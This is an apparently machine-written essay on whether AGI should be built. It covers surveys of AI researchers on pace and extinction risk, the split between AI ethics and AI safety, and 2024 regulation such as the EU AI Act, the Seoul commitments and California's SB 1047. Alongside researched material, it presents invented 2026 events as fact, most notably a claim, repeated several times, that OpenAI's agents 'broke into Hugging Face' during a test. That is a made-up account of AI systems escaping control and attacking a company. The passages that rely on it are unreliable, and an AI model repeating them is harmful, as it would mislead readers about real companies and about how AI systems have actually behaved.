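Researchers were split almost evenly, with 35% wanting slower progress and 39% wanting faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the main practical objection to slowing down, the fear that a rival would race ahead. Even on that assumption, most researchers did not want to slow down. The 35% figure does not measure support for a pause by one company or country, which people might well oppose while wishing that the whole world would go slower.

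"Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. Someone who was happy with that speed might not be happy with the speed in 2026.

The UCL team asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible. About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Someone who disagreed could still want to go quite fast. The question was also about AI in general, and a researcher might want medical imaging software soon but not want AGI built at all.

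The three surveys used different wording and samples, but full speed did not get much support in any of them. It was chosen by 16% of respondents in AI Impacts' survey (if "much faster" counts as full speed), 23% in Field's and 29% in UCL's. Even fewer were outright opposed, with 5% choosing "much slower" and 7% "never". Few AI researchers share the widely publicized views of Andreessen and Yudkowsky.

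Researchers agreed more about what should happen in the meantime. In 2023, 70% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016. Just over half rated the risk that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, as a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents generally did not think this problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Two-thirds of UCL's respondents wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities.

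### Inevitable, but not by scaling

Just over half of UCL's respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team gave no definition of AGI and no date, so someone who thought ChatGPT was close to AGI and someone who didn't expect AGI until 2500 could both have agreed. It is also unclear whether those who agreed meant that the science makes AGI unavoidable or that nobody could stop companies from building it.

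O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The first view doesn't imply the second. One explanation is that enthusiasts both want AGI and expect to get it. Another is that people who see no way to prevent AGI see no point in going slowly, in which case talk of inevitability could weaken support for caution. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

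O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the AAAI members surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it. Neither result contradicts UCL's finding that 51% thought AGI inevitable, since AGI could come by another route. If the UCL and AAAI samples held the same views, at least 27% of researchers would think AGI inevitable but unlikely to come from scaling.

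In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most inclined to think existing methods would be enough to build AGI, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.4 for academics. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about timing. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet can consider safety work on it premature and still worry about AGI itself.

The AAAI also asked its members to choose between designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing AGI directly, and 77% chose the first. Supporters of AGI could also choose that option, so the result is not a vote against building it. Sam Altman, for example, could have chosen it, since OpenAI says it is pursuing AGI and managing the risks. It is more surprising that 23% put the direct pursuit of AGI first, given how hard the alternative was to object to.

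Most of the researchers' forecasts that can be checked seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Producing a publishable theorem is harder than solving a test problem with a known answer, but 2045 now seems a very cautious estimate. This is a modest reason to discount researchers' doubts about scaling as well.

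### What the risk figures depend on

The most quoted number from these surveys is the 5% chance of human extinction. It comes from AI Impacts, which asked all its respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

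AI Impacts also asked each person one of three more direct questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, the median was 5% or 10%, and 41%, 47% or 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The 51% is the top of the range "between 38% and 51%" used to sum up the survey.

Of about 1,300 people asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause such a disaster, 47% said at least 10%. Of about 660 people asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause one, 51% said at least 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause a disaster. With groups of this size, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the drop one would expect if people were working out the probabilities. Naming a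 mechanism seems to make a disaster easier to imagine, and so to offset its lower probability.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. People asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% also put it 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

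Grace and colleagues acknowledge these problems and cite a more extreme example. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included the odds of some other unlikely events. Without such examples, a person may say "5%" to mean "I doubt it, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so they may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes, whereas one would expect lower estimates if the 5% came from carelessness. But people who find AI frightening are likely to think about it more, so this only partly answers the objection.

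The survey can therefore be taken more safely as evidence that many AI researchers do not regard extinction as absurd than as a measurement of 5%. Other surveys support this reading. In a 2022 survey, 36% of language-processing researchers agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2019 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

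Even if the 5% estimate were accurate, it would not show whether respondents wanted AGI. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In Jones's model with γ = 2, whether a 5% risk is worth taking depends on whether AI also lengthens lives, so two researchers who agreed on the risk could reasonably disagree about building AGI.

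### Five per cent and three per cent

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL think such questions have distorted the debate. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and gave them extinction as a topic in advance. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

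*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, by Karanam, a member of the team, overstates the result. The question was about people's greatest worry, so researchers could be concerned about extinction without naming it. If every researcher in the world put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of an election ruined by fake videos at 80%, they might all name fake videos, and existential risk would score zero. People also take precautions against lesser worries, as most parents do when they buy a smoke alarm even though they would say they worry more about their child's schoolwork than about a house fire.

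AI Impacts' own results show the same pattern. Its respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked lower. The two surveys therefore give similar results about what worries researchers most, even though the 5% figure seems alarming and the 3% figure reassuring. The 5% is an estimated probability, while the 3% reflects how the risk ranks among researchers' worries.

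The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some replies were counted in more than one category. A single category of that size would have topped the table. Worries about human use can be combined too, and nearly a quarter of replies mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. With both sides grouped this way, worries about what people will do with AI are still clearly more common than worries about what AI will do by itself, but the ratio is perhaps two to one, compared with three to one for malicious use alone against existential risk alone.

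O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their evidence is mixed. The respondents' worries were mostly the kind people have about normal technologies, but half said that AGI was inevitable, which few people would say of a normal technology. Those who said so were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed) and much less likely to name hype (2%, against 10%).

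According to Tech Brew, 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI as a whole, 33% thought them about equal and 9% saw more risks. The often-quoted figure of 87% adds the first two groups together, so it includes researchers who saw no net benefit. In a British government survey of the public, 57% fell into the same two groups and 28% saw more risks. Again, none of these figures are about AGI, and a person can think that AI has done more good than harm but still want it to stop short of replacing everyone.

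### Who was asked, and who replied

Most people invited to these surveys did not respond. AI Impacts reached about 18,500 working email addresses and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a typical person 16 minutes, and 15% replied. UCL wrote to 99,516 people, paid them nothing and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. Field wrote to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied.

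A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't. But researchers who already feared AI may have been more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. If everyone who did not reply would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the 38% of respondents who put it at 10% or more would shrink to about 6% of those invited. Nobody thinks the bias is that large, but a smaller one is possible.

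AI Impacts tried to prevent self-selection in its survey by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not campaigners. The group also compared samples of people who had and hadn't replied, and found that researchers in industry, women and the most-cited authors were all less likely to respond. These checks are more careful than those in most surveys, but they can't establish what the people who didn't respond thought.

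Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers also objected to the survey's funding links and to the way it framed its questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The other surveys have leanings too. The Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work also supplied most of his safety researchers. UCL's money came from UK Research and Innovation, a public body, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). But the UCL team wanted to show that a few loud voices had misrepresented the field, and an open question about worries was likely to help them do so. It is sensible to consider, for each question, which answer the researchers would have wanted. By that test, the answers on pace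 are among the most trustworthy, because they gave neither side much support.

The surveys also differed in whom they counted as computer scientists. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in leading AI venues. UCL contacted people whose AI papers appeared in an online archive, so its sample included engineers who only used AI and social scientists who studied it. UCL's respondents were in 92 countries, but it contacted them only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China. This is a serious gap because so much of the argument for racing to build AGI depends on what Chinese researchers and officials want.

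These surveys include few of the people most likely to build AGI. Only 16% of Field's respondents worked in industry, and 77% of UCL's worked in universities or research organisations, where few people have the computers to build AGI. AI Impacts found that industry researchers were about 60% as common among those who replied to its survey as among those who didn't. The answers of Field's 14 industry respondents suggest that people in industry are in more of a hurry to build AGI than academics are, but a survey of a few hundred of them is needed.

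It would also be worth asking these researchers about control again, since they all answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

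## Where ethicists stood

There appears to be no comparable poll of ethicists or philosophers on whether people should build AGI, so the evidence of their views comes mostly from their publications. This sample is lopsided because philosophers who are alarmed by AGI have more reason to write about it than those who aren't. The publications show which positions ethicists defended and why, but not how common those positions were.

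### Two communities

Scott Aaronson said in a talk in Texas in November 2022 that, until a few months earlier, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since begun working on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this description is exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

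He thinks the fields differ mainly in emphasis, with safety researchers concentrating on loss of control and ethicists on present harms such as discrimination, deepfakes, loss of privacy and AI's energy use.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often blame AI failures on a badly specified objective, while ethicists blame social systems that carry old inequalities into software. Suppose a hiring program rejects most women. A safety researcher might say that the developers rewarded it for picking people who resembled past employees. An ethicist might ask why most past employees were men, and who decided that software should choose whom to hire.

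The ethics and safety chapter led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell in a report by AAAI (2025) attributes much of the split to disagreement about whether to speculate. AI researchers had overpromised several times and lost the trust of other computer scientists, so they learned to avoid predictions. Many who worked on machine learning wouldn't even call it AI. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the job of thinking about machines more capable than people. In 2016, Dario Amodei and five colleagues turned some of the philosophers' worries into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for people to check.

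AI ethics drew on applied ethics and the social study of technology. Academic AI researchers found it a little easier to support because it dealt with harms that were already happening. Since 2018 it has had two conferences, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Some of its members also distrusted speculation because they suspected companies of playing up extreme dangers to make their products seem important and to draw attention away from harm they were already causing. Conitzer and Russell wonder whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity. A company might benefit if the same idea persuades investors that the technology is enormously powerful.

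Conitzer and Russell think it is misleading to treat present harms as a matter of ethics and future ones as a matter of safety. A self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian is a safety problem today, and building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. In the survey for the same report, 56% of those who answered the ethics questions wanted the ethics and safety communities to coordinate better. The chapter's percentages are consistent with about 160 answers, and the respondents were members of a computer science society, so the result is a weak guide to what ethicists wanted.

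### How separate they are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between ethics and safety researchers by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from about 102,000 at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that matched both ethics and safety keywords were classed as mixed. They then classified authors by their papers and mapped the co-authorships of the 4,564 who had written at least two.

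They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. This figure is hard to interpret because it is higher than the equivalent figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%). It may count mixed authors, who made up 51% of the people on the map, as a separate group. If half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, the division is probably less deep than 83% suggests.

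A clearer measure is the length of the chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Chains of five steps or fewer link 16.9% of such pairs. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%, so the gap is real but modest. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains. But that figure is still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the dependence comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors.

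People can also take each other's arguments seriously without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half of them from AIES and FAccT and half from AI safety. A language model scored each paper on how far it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined ideas from both. The results were:

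| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no engagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Outright rejection | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Connects the fields' concerns without discussing the other's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Discusses the other's positions and connects the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show that it was deliberate. A paper on bias in mortgage decisions can leave out superintelligence simply because it is off topic. Outright hostility was rare, which doesn't fit Aaronson's description very well. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's concerns, 26 of them from ethics. Researchers may be ruder on social media, which the study didn't cover.

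The exact counts depend on judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their scores at first showed fairly weak agreement with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

They also found that only safety papers tried to imagine the world after AGI arrives. This suggests that many AI ethicists have published no view on whether AGI should be built, and that well-known opponents such as Timnit Gebru may not speak for the rest.

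### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

The communities disagreed most bitterly about which AI risks deserved attention. In 2023, after the two open letters, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". As *Big bang, low bar* points out, the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. If officials have time for only one kind of AI risk, discussing extinction leaves them no time for problems such as biased policing software.

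This complaint is older than ChatGPT. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, a scholar in the arts and humanities said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories that make AGI easy to talk about. But the risk that is easiest to talk about may not be the greatest. This version of the complaint is more persuasive because it doesn't accuse anybody of bad faith.

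Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with the safety side, replies that attention to one field takes attention from the other only if the total is fixed. News about extinction might instead make people take all of AI's effects more seriously. He cites signs that AI ethics received more attention and resources during the rest of 2023, although the release of GPT-4 could explain the increase. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing the problems AI ethicists study.

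Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in three online experiments. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, participants remained aware of present threats even after apocalyptic warnings.

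These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about governments and charities, which have limited money and staff. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that gives $10 million to research on rogue AI can't also spend that money helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits.

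Even if attention is limited, whether extinction deserves some of it depends on how likely extinction is. A government could reasonably spend some time on a 5% chance, but time spent on a practically zero chance would be wasted even if nothing else were neglected. Ethicists who call the subject a distraction therefore still need an argument about the risk. Häggström complains that they rarely offer one, and that the arguments they do offer tend not to withstand scrutiny.

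He also suggests psychological reasons why they dismiss the danger. He thinks some have called it science fiction so often that they may have come to believe it, and that those who see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with one that would kill everyone regardless of group. He admits that this is speculative. It is also the weakest part of his essay, because a person can hold a true belief for a bad reason. An ethicist could just as easily suggest that safety researchers believe in the danger because it makes their work seem important.

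Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from ethicists. Geoffrey Hinton did say that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but in the same sentence he said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of cutting off that part when they quoted Hinton.

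Some ethicists reject the choice altogether. Longstaff wants the debate about existential risk to move at least as fast as the technology, but he thinks avoiding destruction is only half the job. The other half is deciding what kind of society to build, and he could not find anyone in politics or the media discussing it. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also works at Google DeepMind, and Gyevnár ask whether bias today and loss of control in the future could both be treated as ways people lose power over their own lives.

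### Similar advice for different reasons

Ethicists who think AGI is a misguided goal and those who think it is dangerous often give the same practical advice. Gebru and Torres, for instance, prefer well-defined systems, a position close to the case for tool AI. Both groups would require companies to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and neither trusts the companies to decide alone.

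A reliable way to control AGI would remove the main objection of many safety researchers, but Torres, who sees superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, would still object. Torres predicts that people who now call for a slowdown will join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström finds the comparison with accelerationists mostly unfair, but he concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction and then kept racing. He adds that until recently many safety researchers avoided even talking about slowing down, for fear of looking like Luddites.

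The two groups also want different things from tool AI. A narrow program for designing viruses could be well defined and easy to test but still alarm a safety researcher. A ban on AGI would not help a man the police arrest because face-recognition software misidentified him.

Ethicists' alliances depended on the question being debated. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, argued alongside Yann LeCun against Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark. LeCun opposes heavy regulation of AI, so he would be an unlikely ally for most ethicists in a debate about what the law should require. Häggström thinks ethicists and safety researchers are natural allies against people who want companies to race ahead. He also suggests that safety researchers talk less about people who might live thousands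 of years from now, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough for concern.

Several philosophers would accept AGI under certain conditions. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so researchers should work on alignment before anyone builds it. Simon Friederich suggests that liberal democracies, if they decide to allow AGI at all, should develop it as a social project over generations, so that no small group of operators controls it. Others analyse the danger without making a recommendation. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) classifies the ways humanity might survive, including by banning the research.

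The Vatican gave a religious answer in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education. The note treats AGI as hypothetical and describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It warns against ceding control of the world's resources to machines, and calls it idolatry to put human creations in the place of God. It does not call for a ban on AGI. It comes closest to calling for a ban when it discusses autonomous weapons, whose use Pope Francis had wanted to prohibit, and the Vatican takes seriously the fear that such weapons could threaten humanity's survival. The note also covers more immediate concerns about work, deepfakes and surveillance.

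### The division by 2026

In 2024 it was easier to say that AI ethicists studied real harms while safety researchers studied imaginary ones. Deborah Raji and colleagues had argued in 2022 that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that had hired the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell. The attack was both a failure of control and a present harm to a company, and it made the 2022 objection much harder to raise about the most advanced systems.

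The safety and ethics communities have also started to meet. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in February 2025, with 700 people attending in person. Of those who answered AAAI's ethics questions, 76% thought this sort of event would help. But Roytburg and Miller found that the association's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The older quarrel also continues in works such as *Whose Safety?* (2026).

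Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethicists had begun to publish on subjects once left mainly to safety researchers, such as how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Writers who covered both ethics and safety rarely disputed that competition makes companies neglect safety. They disagreed mainly about whether companies and governments could make credible or enforceable promises to cooperate.

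## Where regulators and legislators stood

In 2024, governments wrote a great deal about AI but rarely addressed whether AGI should be built. Only one of the year's main official texts took a clear position, and it favored building AGI. The others set rules for powerful models, collected safety promises from companies or called for more research, and several never used the term AGI.

### The European threshold

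The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most detailed of these texts. Its opening recital lists the aim to "improve the functioning of the internal market" first, then adds the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act comes closest to a view on AGI in another recital, which states that AI should serve "as a tool for people". Recitals explain a law but are not binding. An opponent of AGI might read this one as support for tool AI, though OpenAI would probably call its AGI a tool for people too.

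The part of the Act most relevant to AGI covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Some of these belong to a stricter class, models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the test for membership, which works roughly like this:

- The developer adds up the computation used to train the model. If the total is above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the law presumes that the model belongs in the class.
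- The developer can argue that its model is an exception.
- The Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.
- The Commission has to update the threshold when better algorithms or chips make it out of date.

Compute is counted cumulatively. A company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a first training run and 3 × 10^24 on further training would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, although neither run would have done so alone.

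The threshold is close to the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. Computation is as imperfect a measure of danger here as in Aguirre's plan, but the EU uses it only to decide which developers have extra duties, so mistakes do less harm. A harmless model above the threshold has to go through some unnecessary tests, and the Commission can still apply the extra duties to a dangerous model below it.

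The extra duties are mostly about testing. According to a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, developers have to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model exists. The risks lawmakers had in mind, listed on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. European lawmakers had clearly heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they treated loss of control as a risk for companies to manage, in the same list as disinformation and discrimination, and did not ask whether the companies should be trying to build AGI.

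The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's stricter class is for "the most advanced models" at any given time, so the models in it may change. The class depends on how models compare with one another, whereas most definitions of AGI compare a system with people. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work would therefore come under the same rules as the model it replaced, and reaching AGI would not trigger any new duties.

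The EU AI Act also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before a company puts them on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that trained an AGI and kept it for research might therefore fall outside the Act. This exemption makes sense for most products, which can't harm customers before they go on sale, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did their damage during a test.

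### Promises in Seoul

The AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 produced a promise that covered AI development. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. Both are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and neither mentions AGI.

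The ministers recognised that a model might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024). Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement.

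Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies. Each company promised to publish the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

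The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came closer than any other official text of 2024 to a conditional "no" to building AGI. Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, which shows how little a voluntary promise can bind a company under pressure from competitors.

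By the time of the Seoul summit, there was already reason to doubt developers' commitments. Four leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

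### Too much attention to AGI, or too little

Some legislators thought their governments were already too worried about distant dangers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The report opens by contrasting people who think the technology is over-hyped with those who fear machines that "will one day far outstrip our comprehension and, ultimately, control". The committee did not have to decide between them, because it had limited its inquiry to the next three years.

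Within that period, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought some "apocalyptic" warnings were exaggerated, Silicon UK reported. It found that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted ministers to promote the industry and address nearer-term risks to security and society. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Antoniou, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, lists stronger supervision by regulators and copyright protection among the committee's other priorities.

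When the Lords debated the report in November, one peer was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of meaningful regulation outside the EU, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

On 17 September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from people who had worked at the leading AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that outsiders often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, but that the companies were serious about building it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI could be as little as three years away. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified.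 The witnesses mostly wanted more openness, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

Former staff are very good witnesses to what a company intends and how it treats safety, but they are less reliable on when AGI will arrive, because people who expect it soon are more likely to take such jobs. The senators did not need an accurate forecast, however, to conclude that several companies were trying to build AGI and that no law had been written for it.

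In May, four senators, two from each party, published a plan for AI in the Senate. Led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, they recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They noted that nobody agreed on what AGI was, and asked Senate committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. This order is sensible, but it postpones the question of whether AGI should be built. In December a House task force published a 273-page report. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes it as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation.

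In September 2024, an advisory body to the United Nations secretary-general published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments and a fund to help poorer countries. The body did not recommend creating an international AI agency, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. It took no position on whether AGI should be built.

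China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, is more explicit about the danger. It lists future risks, including that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The framework is non-binding guidance and does not propose giving up advanced AI. It was published two months before an American commission recommended racing China to AGI.

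### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the hardest-fought AI bill in the United States in 2024. The legislature passed it in August. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Wiener told TechCrunch, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen", and he wanted to act before harms occurred this time.

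The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, and to versions of them that cost over $10 million to adapt. Its developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled;
- test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage;
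- keep the model off the market if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable;
- protect employees who reported violations.

The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke these rules. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules, and the bill also included plans for a public computing service for researchers.

SB 1047 would have let developers train an AGI, but required them to take safety precautions before training began and barred them from releasing a model that posed unreasonable risks. This made it much closer to the companies' own position, that AGI should be built carefully, than to a moratorium. The main difference from the companies' position was that a company could have been taken to court for breaking its promises.

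Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, even though it would have applied to his own company. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Meta, Google and the investors at a16z also opposed it, as did the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and Representative Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after the legislature made some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's leading position at risk.

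Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agrees with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejects the view that there is no problem to solve. He gives three main reasons for refusing to sign.

First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". This is an odd objection to the bill, because the danger of smaller models doesn't make a law on large ones bad, and the usual remedy for a law that covers too little is to pass another. The objection works better as a warning that legislators might think the job was finished once they had dealt with the large models.

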